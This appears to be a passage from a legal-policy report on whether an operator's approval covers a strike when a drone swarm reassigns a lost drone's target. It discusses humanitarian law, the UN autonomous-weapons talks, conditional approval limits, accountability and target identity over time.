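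Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the Protocol's article on legal reviews of new weapons, makes the attack more central. In 2013 it called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". "Meaningful human control" became a slogan of the UN debate, but "over individual attacks" matters more for reassignment. In later papers for the UN talks, the group argued that the law assumes a person applies legal judgement to each attack. If a state could stretch the word "attack" to cover a whole campaign, one judgement at the start would formally satisfy the rules, and they would protect civilians less.

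Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, provided the attack has limits in space and time that a person can grasp. Its version of the attack view is therefore less strict than the one in the worked example. If all four drones strike one small site within a few minutes, switching targets among them could remain part of the attack the operator judged, but switching to a site across town an hour later could not.

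Richard Moyes, who leads the group, also argues that a person's decision loses its meaning when nobody can tell how the machine arrived at its choice, what sources it used or whether its data were out of date, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). An operator who learns of a reassignment only when the new target is hit would have known none of these things beforehand.

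Burak Oktenli, who wrote the article, also applies the argument to the design stage. He describes three ways to build a swarm, each with a different allocation of human decisions. In the first, each drone engages only when its own threshold is met, which leaves a chain of individual confirmations. In the second, the drones follow a leader, so everything depends on whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do. In the third, the operation counts as a success when enough drones get through, and heavy losses are accepted from the start. Reassignment fits most naturally with the third design, where Oktenli finds responsibility hardest to trace because no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful.

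Oktenli concludes that a commander can't find a human decision afterwards if the design never called for one. This is a strong argument against claiming after a strike that the operator had implicitly approved the replacement. He would add the check to the weapons review under the Protocol's Article 36, where a reviewer should be able to state in advance where human judgement enters each mode of operation. His piece is an opinion article, and its three designs are simplified types drawn from reporting on Ukraine, so it is better evidence of how a specialist sees the problem than of what the law requires.

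### One attack or many

This report has so far treated the replacement drone's strike as a separate attack. A defender of carry-over can reply that the operator approved a single attack by four drones on an enemy position, and that losing one drone and redirecting another are events within that attack. Similarly, an artillery officer who orders sixty rounds doesn't decide again when one gun jams and the others fire its share. Oktenli himself compares the two cases, writing that the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution bind a commander who uses a swarm exactly as they bind one who orders an artillery strike.

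State practice gives this reading some support. About ten states, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the Protocol that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage anticipated from the attack considered as a whole, and not only from isolated or particular parts of it. The Pentagon's manual takes the same position. Even the ICRC's 1987 commentary accepts that a commander can judge a coordinated attack across many places only as a whole.

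Whether a strike is lawful can depend on whether the attack is taken to be the single strike or the whole raid. Suppose the staff expected the whole raid to harm one civilian, and the reassignment raises that to four. Four casualties might be excessive for a single launcher. But a reasonable commander might judge them not excessive for destroying the radar, the launcher and the truck, which together opens a safe corridor for the helicopters. Australia's declaration would support that judgment, because it counts the security of the attacking forces as part of the advantage. The numbers are only illustrative, since the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian casualties and military targets.

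If the raid is one attack, the operator's approval covers reassignment. The operator judged the expected harm and advantage of the raid as a whole, and the replacement drone belongs to the raiding force and strikes an objective on the raid's list. No new decision is needed unless the raid's total expected harm or advantage changes enough to upset that judgement.

The weak step is the inference from the declarations, which concern how to count military advantage. They don't define an attack or limit its length or extent, and they don't change the other duties. A commander who has properly weighed the raid as a whole must still verify each objective and take feasible precautions in choosing each weapon. In the worked example, moving one of the radar's drones might have spared the school, and the advantage of the whole raid doesn't excuse a failure to consider that.

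Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol also bars forces from bombarding several clearly separated military objectives in a town as if they were one. The drafters wrote the rule to prevent area bombing, and it doesn't forbid a coordinated raid with precise weapons. But it shows that they did not want commanders to disregard the civilians between targets by treating those targets as one. Anyone who counts the advantage of the whole raid must in fairness also count all of its harm, including the small amounts that several reassignments add.

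There is also no agreed point at which one attack becomes two. Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 involved roughly 100 drones and targets spread over several time zones. Planners conceived it as one operation. Individual pilots reportedly flew the drones, so no software was reassigning them. If it were legally one attack, the advantage gained at one base could be weighed against civilian deaths at another thousands of kilometres away, which strains the requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct". Four drones over one position within ten minutes are a much easier case, and calling their strikes one attack seems to me at least as natural as calling them several.

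Even in the easy case, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack limits the approval, which covers the raid only on the facts as the operator understood them. Once it becomes apparent that the raid will cause excessive harm, because of a late arrival beside a school or for any other reason, the attack must stop, at least in the part that causes the harm. Defenders of the one-attack reading can't dismiss that part as too small to count, because their own reading includes the extra harm in the total that has to stay proportionate.

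The words "becomes apparent" are hard to apply when no person is watching, because it isn't clear to whom anything could become apparent. A supporter of carry-over can point to ordinary missiles, many of which nobody can recall after launch. Their use is lawful, and the duty to suspend has no practical effect once they are in flight.

The comparison with an ordinary missile is weak. While a missile is in flight, conditions around the target may change in ways the attacker can't fully foresee. After a reassignment, some of the change comes from the attacker's own side, and the swarm's software has the new arrival time, route and warhead as data before the drone turns. A commander who chose a system that has this information but can't act on it or pass it on would struggle to claim to have taken all feasible precautions. Article 57(1) supports the same conclusion, since it requires constant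 care to spare civilians in military operations, a wider category than attacks. A force therefore can't avoid the duty of care by classing the reassignment as a step within an attack.

The one-attack reading removes the need for a fresh approval each time a drone changes its target, but the duties on means, methods and suspension still apply to the changed strike. A person, or a limit set by a person, must catch any material change. Directive 3000.09 has a similar safeguard, a duty to end an engagement or seek additional operator input, which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes as a return to direct human control.

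### The UN expert group's draft

States have tried to write rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from 2024 to 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus, on the condition that nothing was agreed until everything was. Its description of the weapons covers a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A swarm is easily such a combination, but it is doubtful that the swarm in the worked example meets the condition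 about human intervention, since a person selected all three targets. The text adds, however, that a weapon isn't excluded merely because a person set its target parameters. The draft probably applies to reassignment among approved targets only by analogy.

The draft would prohibit the use of such weapons if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It would also call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it lists measures that states "should" take to secure it. Three of them bear on a replacement drone:

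- those responsible for the weapons can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the system undertakes on its own;
- the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention;
- the weapons operate within a defined perimeter and strike only military objects.

The second measure comes closest to a rule on reassignment, but its effect depends on two undefined terms, "system" and "significantly". If the system is the individual drone, sending it to a different target looks like a modification of its mission. If the system is the whole swarm, as the group's own description suggests, the list of targets is the same before and after the loss, and arguably nothing has been modified. Changing the order of targets might not be significant, but using a new warhead beside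 a school surely would be. The word "significantly" caused concern among participants in January 2026, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

Participants later read the clause in opposite ways. In September, Human Rights Watch urged delegates to retain what it described as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. Its statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), would support requiring a new human decision for the launcher, at least if each drone is a system. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said the corresponding paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, and denied that the text created any new legal standard. On Turkey's reading, a swarm could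 keep reassigning its approved targets without further human approval.

This reflects a disagreement about what the law already requires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records an exchange in which the United States maintained that the law of war does not itself require human control. Britain accepted the point but argued that control is essential to compliance, because people must be able to make informed judgements about the weapons and control their effects. Brazil added that the degree of control should vary with the system, the environment and the mission. The United States is right about the wording, since Article 57 sets out what people must do and contains no term like "control". But the British reply matters more for reassignment, because a person who can't learn of a change of weapon can't weigh its consequences.

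Delegates were still arguing over the paragraph on judgement and control late in the group's final session. According to another UN transcript, one delegation wanted to keep the concept of human control because it helps determine who is legally responsible if operating an autonomous weapon leads to a war crime. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told the review conference's preparatory committee.

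### The November 2026 review conference

The ICRC had asked the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, to launch negotiations on a binding treaty, with the expert group's text as the baseline. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations immediately. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, states instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules.

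The verb was a compromise. Some delegations refused to have "negotiate" in the mandate, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of binding negotiations.

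The new mandate runs for two years. A group of governmental experts is to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC, however, regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

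The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A clause requiring human intervention before a swarm changed its mission would have to be acceptable to the United States and Russia as well as to the states that want a treaty. Until such a text exists, a commander whose swarm reassigns a target is bound by the existing rules on attacks, which do not settle whether the swarm's strikes count as one attack or many.

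## The view that approval holds within conditions set beforehand

On the third view, the operator gives conditional approval to destroy the launcher within stated limits. A replacement drone that stays within those limits needs no new decision. If its strike would break a limit, it must get fresh approval or leave the launcher alone. This view doesn't depend on whether a swarm's strikes count as one attack or many.

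The closest arguments to this view concern weapons that lose their sensors or radio link, or software unrelated to weapons. Applying them to a drone that takes over a lost neighbour's target extends them beyond their original cases.

### Deciding once, but early

Even on the attack view, a person can choose the weapon and weigh the harm before launch. Suppose the staff spend an hour studying a launcher they plan to strike. They compare light and heavy warheads, look at the approaches from the north and east, and find out when the school next door lets out. An operator who gets a request mid-flight may have a minute and a small screen. The earlier decision is likely to be better informed, except about what changes afterwards. So the approval should hold while the facts the staff relied on stay as they assumed, and lapse when one changes.

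Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that training can speed up people's use of rules of thumb, but not the slow, reflective reasoning that hard ethical choices need. People therefore have to do that reasoning before the mission.

Armed forces already delegate to people within limits set beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026; a different work from Devitt's) describes mission command, in which a commander sets the intent, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and subordinates make the local decisions. NATO has adopted this as its overall philosophy of command. Air-defence crews work under more mechanical rules. Under the status "weapons tight", cited in Blaze Media's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile but need no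 separate permission for each shot.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" for software agents. The software may act inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and outside it must either refer the matter to someone or do nothing. The more serious the action, the more certain the software must be that it is inside the envelope.

Mission command relies on the subordinate's judgment, which a drone lacks. A lieutenant who sees children come out of a school will hold fire even if the order never mentioned children, but a drone will do so only if someone has programmed it to. Limits for a drone therefore have to state what an order to a lieutenant can leave out, and Devitt expects orders to machines to be much more detailed for this reason.

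### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes recording the early decision in a document she calls an advance control directive. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients write down the treatments they want or refuse in case they later can't decide for themselves. The medical version shows that the law can accept an earlier decision as binding on what other people do later, even when the result may be death.

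She considers the preparation more important than the commander's signature. The commander, legal advisers, simulation specialists and other experts run the mission in simulation, slowing down events that are too fast to follow and speeding up those that are too slow. She suggests breaking a swarm's collective behaviour into parts and showing people how it performs under many different risks. The commander then signs a directive covering the period when nobody will be able to intervene.

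Devitt lists nine kinds of content and leaves the specifics to each state. They include:

- what the system can do, and the terrain and weather it can cope with;
- the types of mission authorised and their parameters;
- the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals and risk preferences;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- safety procedures, the handling of damaged platforms, and the records to keep.

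Nothing on the list covers one drone taking over another's target, though the mission parameters would be the obvious place for it. Her example of a change the system handles in flight is an unexpected loss of fuel that shortens its range. Losing a drone is the same sort of change for a swarm, since it affects what the swarm can do but not what the commander wants.

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and few planning conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that planners can restrict it to functions they can plan for. This answers only part of the problem, since many directives fail because circumstances change, and circumstances around a launcher change too.

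The two documents also differ in that patients sign for their own bodies, whereas the people near the launcher have agreed to nothing. Devitt considers the objection that commanders don't risk their lives by signing, and replies that they do risk legal blame and lasting psychological injury. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't make the directive a form of consent.

### Permission tied to evidence

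A directive fixes the decision before launch. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli discusses what should happen to that decision in flight. He separates legal authority, which only commanders and operators have, from a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input. In his view, each permission needs particular evidence to justify it, such as a steady track of the target or a reliable position fix, and should end when that evidence is lost.

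His main concern is how a weapon regains permission to strike. He describes a loitering munition, a weapon that can wait in the air for a target, inside an area that a commander has approved. The munition loses its data link and satellite navigation, and the software rightly withdraws that permission. Then one reading improves for a few seconds. If permission returned as soon as that reading crossed a threshold, the weapon could switch repeatedly between striking and holding off.

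Engineers prevent this in ordinary machines by using one threshold for switching on and another for switching off. A thermostat that starts the heating at 19 degrees and stops it at 21 doesn't keep clicking on and off. Oktenli wants a similar rule for permission. It should shrink immediately, but return only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input. A single clean reading shouldn't cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones. He proposes no universal number, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition circling near civilians.

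The part of his proposal most relevant to reassignment is that a recovered permission should stay tied to the evidence that justified it. If the sensor data, software version, position fix or target track changes before the strike, the old authorisation should not carry over automatically.

Oktenli writes about a single weapon that loses and regains permission. A replacement drone, though, changes most of that list at once, since it has its own camera, position fix and track of the launcher. Applied literally, his rule would end the approval at every reassignment, even between identical drones. On a milder reading, the operator's approval stays in force, but the replacement has to meet the same standard of evidence with its own sensors. This fits better with the rest of his proposal, in which reviewers examine, before the weapon enters service, the evidence required for each class of action.

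A simulation shows that software can tie a person's approval to a specific threat. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) modelled two drones and a ground vehicle defending a coast against an intruding drone. The software released a mission only when it held a confirmed threat and a person's authorisation for that same threat, both valid at the same time. The authorisation expired after 15 seconds and the threat confirmation after 10, so a late authorisation could not release a mission once the confirmation had expired. The software released no missions in 60 runs with conflicting, badly timed or unauthorised evidence.

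The simulation also exposed two problems that a conditional approval would have to avoid. The software treated a threat as confirmed for ten seconds from when it issued the confirmation, even though the camera evidence could already be up to about two seconds old. An authorisation also didn't expire on use, so while it lasted and the sensors kept reconfirming the threat, the software could send further missions against the same target. A two-second delay would seldom matter for a parked launcher, but a picture of the street beside it could be an hour old.

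### What the approval would contain

Conditional approval has no standard form. The conditions below combine these proposals with the duties the law of war already imposes on each attack.

**Target identity.** The approval names the object and its position, and states what the attacking drone's own sensors must confirm before it strikes.

The time limit on an approval should be counted from when the evidence was collected, not from when the approval was signed. If the strike has a time-limited purpose, such as protecting a helicopter flight, the approval should end when that purpose does.

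Permitted weapons and directions of attack should be set together, because a heavy warhead from the north and a light one from the east may each be acceptable when a heavy one from the east is not.

One condition is a ceiling on the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects made before the strike. The estimate has to be for the warhead, route and time that the replacement drone would use. Without such an estimate, the condition is not met.

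The approval states how many drones may go to the target in total and what counts as a loss. Otherwise the swarm could treat a drone that has gone silent as lost and send a second, then a third.

When a replacement breaks a condition, the software asks a person whether to strike. If no one answers by the last moment the strike can be called off, the drone doesn't strike, because striking by default would make the request only a notification. The approval also has to state what the drone does instead.

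Investigators need a record of the limits and who set them, the evidence for the loss, the result of each check, and any request and reply. Oktenli's piece for the Lieber Institute adds details of how the machine identified the target, such as whether the sensors agreed, the probability the software assigned to its identification, and whether that identification shifted back and forth before it settled.

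### The four drones again

In the worked example, the defenders shot down the launcher's drone, and the software sent the truck's drone in its place. Suppose the first drone was due at 10:00 and the helicopters will come within the launcher's range at 10:05. The operator's conditions, and the replacement's performance against them, might look like this:

| Condition | What the operator set | The truck's drone | Result |
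|---|---|---|---|
| Target identity | The launcher at its listed position, confirmed by the attacking drone | Can confirm it on approach | Holds |
| Expiry | 10:05 | Arrives at 10:07 | Fails |
| Weapon | Light warhead | Heavier warhead | Fails |
| Direction | North or north-west, away from the school | East | Fails |
| Expected civilian harm | An estimate below the ceiling for this warhead, route and time | Nobody has made one | Fails |
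| Attempts | Two drones, the second only after a confirmed loss | Second drone, and another drone filmed the first one falling | Holds |
| No answer | Do not strike; resume the first task | Nobody replies | Returns to the truck |
| Record | All checks and requests | Software logs four failures and one unanswered request | Complete |

Any one of the four failures would stop the strike, and the software can find all four before the drone turns. Checking early also matters because the truck's own approval may expire while the drone makes a useless detour.

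The swarm can still reach the launcher in other ways. Suppose one of the two drones assigned to the radar, with its light warhead, can arrive from the north-west at 10:04, and the staff estimated that strike before launch. The strike meets every condition. If the truck's drone stays on the truck, the expected value of the raid is 12.6, compared with 13.3 for the software's first choice. If the truck's drone takes the vacant place at the radar instead, the total returns to 13.3, so the limits do not reduce the raid's value by the software's measure. This works only if the radar's own conditions allow a heavier warhead and the new arrival time.

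That is a lucky case. If neither of the radar's drones could reach the launcher by 10:05, the swarm could achieve at most 10.5 without a new approval, and the launcher would still be there when the helicopters arrived. An operator who gives conditional approval accepts that possibility, and one who is unwilling to accept it should set different limits beforehand.

### Objections

An operator could set conditions so broad that this view differs little from the target view, for example by approving strikes on the launcher with any warhead, from any side, until midnight. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a pressure towards such approvals in office software. When a program asks for permission too seldom, old permissions stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. When it asks too often, people tire of it and grant broad permissions that stay in force.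 Operators in a war are unlikely to be more patient with frequent requests.

One remedy is to let an approval cover only combinations of warhead, direction and time for which someone has estimated the harm. Approval until midnight would then need separate estimates for school hours, the end of the school day and the evening. This makes broad approvals laborious, though software could produce hundreds of estimates that nobody reads. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report mainly on drone swarms in disaster response, that principles such as human control tend to turn into audit trails and checklists that may show control only on paper. A better test is whether the approver can explain, without the form, why the limits were set as they were.

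A harder problem is that nobody can list every change that might matter. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Operators can partly avoid this problem by stating what is allowed, so that everything else is ruled out by default. But that works only for the things the conditions mention. If children walk up to the launcher, conditions on the warhead, direction and time are still met, so the drone will stop only if it looks for people and its software treats them as a reason to stop. A short expiry time makes an unlisted change less likely, because less can happen in five minutes than in an hour, but it does not detect one that occurs.

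Armed forces don't demand this much of ordinary missiles, so the comparison is awkward here too. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that a radar-guided missile finds and destroys its radar without human supervision after launch, even if the radar is on top of a school. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt 2021) offers a reason to expect more of newer weapons. Devitt writes that for most of history, people have regarded harm from a change between launch and impact as terrible but not immoral, because whoever fired had acted on the best knowledge available. She asks about a projectile that could abort when a child walks into the building, and thinks that preventing the harm seems just. A drone that can take a new target in flight is much closer to her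 projectile than to an ordinary missile.

Proportionality raises a different objection, because a ceiling limits the harm but ignores any fall in the military advantage. Once the helicopters have flown past, even harm below the ceiling might be excessive. Devitt adds that commanders must judge for themselves what is proportionate, rather than comply with an objective measure. Courts do ask what a reasonable commander would have decided, but answering that still requires judgement.

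The objection defeats any scheme in which software decides that a strike is proportionate because its estimated civilian harm is below a set number. It is weaker against a ceiling that records a commander's judgement about one target, for one purpose, over a few minutes, which is why the expiry time has to depend on the purpose. The ceiling also can't be the only rule on harm. If two drones could both strike the launcher within it, the duty to minimise civilian harm still favours the less harmful one, so the software would have to compare the harm from each rather than accept whichever has the higher expected value.

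The last objection, a military one, is that if weapons stop when their evidence is poor, an enemy will jam them constantly and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and navigation, and that giving a weapon full permission on bad evidence doesn't defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He would have planners decide beforehand what a weapon may still do when degraded. It might lose permission to strike but keep permission to navigate, follow the target or relay data, and it might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agree. He also warns that if permission returns after one good reading, the enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by interfering intermittently.

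His reply is convincing when no evidence supports a permission. But a launcher protected by jamming may shoot down a helicopter and kill its crew. Commanders can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a launcher in an empty field than for one beside a school, but they should make that choice when they set the limits. If the software can relax those limits under pressure, they will fail in the circumstances the operator wrote them for.

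### Who answers for a reassigned strike

Oktenli warns in his Lieber Institute article that nobody can find a human decision afterwards if the design never called for one. The warning applies directly to reassignment, because if the software reassigns drones without checking any limits, an investigator who asks who decided to send a heavy warhead from the east will find that the choice came from a formula.

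A system's design determines whether people can set limits on it, but if they can, they may set different limits for each mission. In Golden Horde, for example, engineers wrote the plays, while planners loaded the rules of engagement. Conditional approval depends on such a design. It lets investigators identify by name who set the limits, when, and at what values, and ask whether those values were reasonable.

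Oktenli draws on a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which gives four reasons why accountability is difficult when weapons act autonomously: the law is unsettled, some software is unpredictable, many people contribute, and commanders find it hard to foresee what the system will do when they commit to using it. Limits set beforehand help mainly with the last problem, by narrowing what the commander has to foresee.

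If a replacement drone stays within the approved limits and kills civilians, the approver has decided on that strike and should answer for it. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have set those limits. If the drone breaks a limit because the software ignored it, the approver did not decide on that strike but may be blamed anyway. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to blame the operator nearest the system, and a signed form makes the approver easier to blame.

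Devitt limits such blame by holding that people are responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, understood the circumstances and were able to act on their intentions. A commander who received partial information to suit someone else's agenda does not meet these conditions, and neither does an operator who hurriedly accepted the default values without knowing that the swarm could send the truck's drone to the launcher.

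Commanders decide whether to use a particular swarm in a particular place and who may set its limits. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should understand the directive for each autonomous system under them and accept ultimate responsibility for its use. Oktenli wants commanders' legal advisers to understand in operational terms how the swarm reaches a decision, because a court will ask who decided and on what basis.

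*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an Australian proposal, would require that a system either be unable to engage outside the mission's approved parameters or refer any such engagement to an identified commander, with details of the proposed act. Among the consequences of an engagement beyond those parameters, it lists a commander's responsibility for failing to prevent or punish a breach.

Engineers decide whether the software checks limits at all, yet they are the hardest to hold to account under the law of war. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2026) describes accountability as murky because it is spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers. War-crimes law generally requires intent or knowledge, and a programmer who wrote an assignment formula with no term for civilians years earlier, without knowing of this school, had neither.

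Devitt considers a model from proposed Australian rules for self-driving cars, which would make the company responsible for accidents while its software is driving. She doesn't think the model transfers to war, because force there serves political ends and other countries must be able to connect it to particular people. Her directive would still record which functions the manufacturer is responsible for, which could at least support a contract claim.

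Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, with no exception for acts that went beyond an approval. For the state, whether the approval carried over therefore matters mainly as evidence of whether its forces took the precautions the law requires.

Under treaty wording proposed in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm within the parameters of its authorisation, even if nobody took part in the individual targeting decision. The state could avoid responsibility by showing both that the system had exceeded a required score for human control at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. Copying this clause for drones would be a mistake, because a state could then use this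 defence for a reassigned strike that broke every limit but not for one that a person had actually considered.

Commentators disagree about how much new law this needs. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the rules on who bears responsibility have not caught up with the weapons. Oktenli thinks the existing law is enough if it is applied earlier, when someone chooses the swarm's architecture. He seems right about the state's responsibility. But there may still be strikes that no individual intended or foresaw, and better-designed approvals would make these rarer without making anyone individually culpable for those that remain.

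### What a legal review can check before fielding

A review under Article 36 of the Protocol, or the legal review that Directive 3000.09 requires for American weapons, can establish whether the software accepts limits, who sets them, and whether a replacement drone inherits the lost drone's limits or starts with none. It can also look at what happens when nobody answers. Oktenli points out that the review doesn't have to work at machine speed, because reviewers can examine in advance the rules by which a weapon gains and loses permission.

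Tests can then show whether the weapon follows those rules. Oktenli proposes that testers plot a weapon's permissions throughout a simulated electronic attack to see whether they shrink when they should and whether they return too soon. The Pentagon's test manual for autonomous systems already calls for trials under electronic attack and in degraded states, but he finds that it doesn't yet call for measuring the weapon's permissions. For a swarm, testers could add a lost drone to the same trial and see which permissions its replacement starts with.

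Reviewers should also ask which part of the system enforces the limits. Borghoff and colleagues gave each simulated vehicle a safety check that could veto commands, then fed the system forged missions and compromised its components. The veto prevented every resulting collision when a separate gate enforced it, but none when the compromised component had to enforce it on itself. The veto concerned physical safety, not the law of war, and the test was a simulation. Still, the result suggests that the software that picks the replacement target shouldn't be the only thing checking whether that target is allowed.

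A review before fielding can't check the values an operator enters the night before a raid. It can confirm that a ceiling on expected harm exists, but not that its value is sensible for a launcher beside a school. It also can't guarantee that the data will be accurate. Oktenli warns that an enemy who distorts a swarm's shared picture over weeks may leave the swarm's internal records consistent, so he wants states to check the integrity of the inputs as well as the logs. Every condition in the table could hold, and the log could be complete, even though the object at the listed position was no longer the launcher the operator had approved.

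## Whether it is still the same target when the second drone arrives

The launcher the operator approved may have driven off, so the object at the listed position may be something else even if no enemy has tampered with the swarm's data. This matters on every view of approval, but most on the target view. If the replacement drone strikes a different object, the operator's approval does not cover the strike even on that view.

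Even if the second drone finds the right object, it may no longer be a lawful target. Staff may move out of a headquarters, or a gunner may lose consciousness. How likely this is depends on the kind of target and how long nobody has been watching it.

### How a target keeps its identity

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one they assessed. Headquarters staff can do most of this from a file, days ahead. The confirmation, which NATO doctrine calls positive identification, requires observing the object itself shortly before the strike. Sari accepts that a machine could in principle do the confirmation.

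He writes about weapons that choose their own targets, so applying his argument to a drone that replaces a lost one extends it. His main point is that the duty concerns a particular object, not a class of objects. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that a sensor has detected a launcher rather than a lorry. Reassignment adds another problem, because a drone can correctly recognise a launcher that isn't the one the operator approved.

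Continuous observation is the best way to close that gap. If a camera has kept the launcher in view since the approval, the vehicle now in view is the same one, even if it has crossed town. This no longer holds if the vehicle disappears under trees, or if two similar vehicles pass close together and the tracking software confuses them.

A last known position is enough to identify a building. It is also good evidence for identifying a parked vehicle, but it gets weaker with every minute the vehicle is unobserved.

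Recognition by type compares what a sensor detects with stored examples. It can show that an object is a launcher of a certain model, but not which of an army's many launchers of that model it is. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles an area and attacks radars whose signals match a stored library, has the same limit. As Sari explains, the signal is the feature that defines the category of target, so a match is strong evidence that the object is a hostile radar. It doesn't show which one. The Harpy's users don't need to know, because they never approved a particular radar, but someone who has approved one does.

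Losing a drone can interrupt observation of the launcher, because the lost drone may have been the one watching it. If it was sending pictures to the others, the gap starts with the last picture it sent. If another drone also has the launcher in view, there may be no gap. The time since the last sighting therefore matters more than the delay between the two drones. A replacement could arrive ten seconds after the first drone was due and still be looking for a vehicle that nobody has seen for half an hour, as the first drone would have been.

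### Buildings and parked vehicles

A replacement drone that flies to the right coordinates will find the right building, and a seven-minute delay makes almost no difference to that. But the building's use may have changed, sometimes long before anyone approved the strike.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students died, but Reuters had not independently confirmed that figure in *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026). According to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), a wall had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data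 may have been to blame. Four months after the strike, Frankel (2026) attributed the deaths to a US missile in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, but wrote that the full story was still unknown.

Nothing in these reports suggests that a swarm or a reassignment was involved. But if the explanation about old data is right, a check of the building's position would have passed at every stage, including for a replacement weapon. A replacement carries over any mistake in the original approval along with the coordinates. The school's playground markings were visible from space, so a camera on an approaching drone might well have picked them up, but that helps only if a person or the software is checking for signs that the file is wrong.

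National manuals require the attacker to keep checking the target. Sari cites the British manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has deployed elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, the attacker must still verify a target that is on an approved list.

How late the checking has to continue is less clear. The ICRC, as Sari quotes it, wants information collected and analysed "up to the launch of the attack". If a whole raid is one attack, its launch might be the moment the drones take off, and a later change of drone would then need no new verification. Sari thinks the duty lasts until the engagement begins, which would require a check before the replacement strikes. His reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because information that was current at take-off may be out of date when the drone arrives. On either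 reading, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies.

If a vehicle is parked, its position and type together are good evidence that it is the same target after a short gap. If the replacement drone finds a launcher of the right model on the exact spot seven minutes later, it is very probably the same launcher, because otherwise the first would have had to leave and another arrive in that time. If the spot is empty, the drone has no approved target there.

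A launcher of the right model found 300 metres from the approved position is a harder case. The operator approved the launcher, not its parking place, so a supporter of the target view can argue that the approval still holds, but only by assuming that this is the same launcher. The operator can decide beforehand what the drone should do. Similarly, with the SPICE-250 guided bomb, made by the Israeli company Rafael, an operator assigns each bomb a target, and the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that can't find its target may strike another object.

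### A vehicle that has driven off

A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers two-thirds of a kilometre each minute, so after seven minutes it can be 4.7 km away. If nobody knows which way it went, it could be anywhere in a circle with that radius:

$$A = \pi (vt)^2 = \pi \times (4.67\ \text{km})^2 \approx 68\ \text{km}^2$$

That is somewhat larger than Manhattan. Because the time is squared, doubling the gap quadruples the area.

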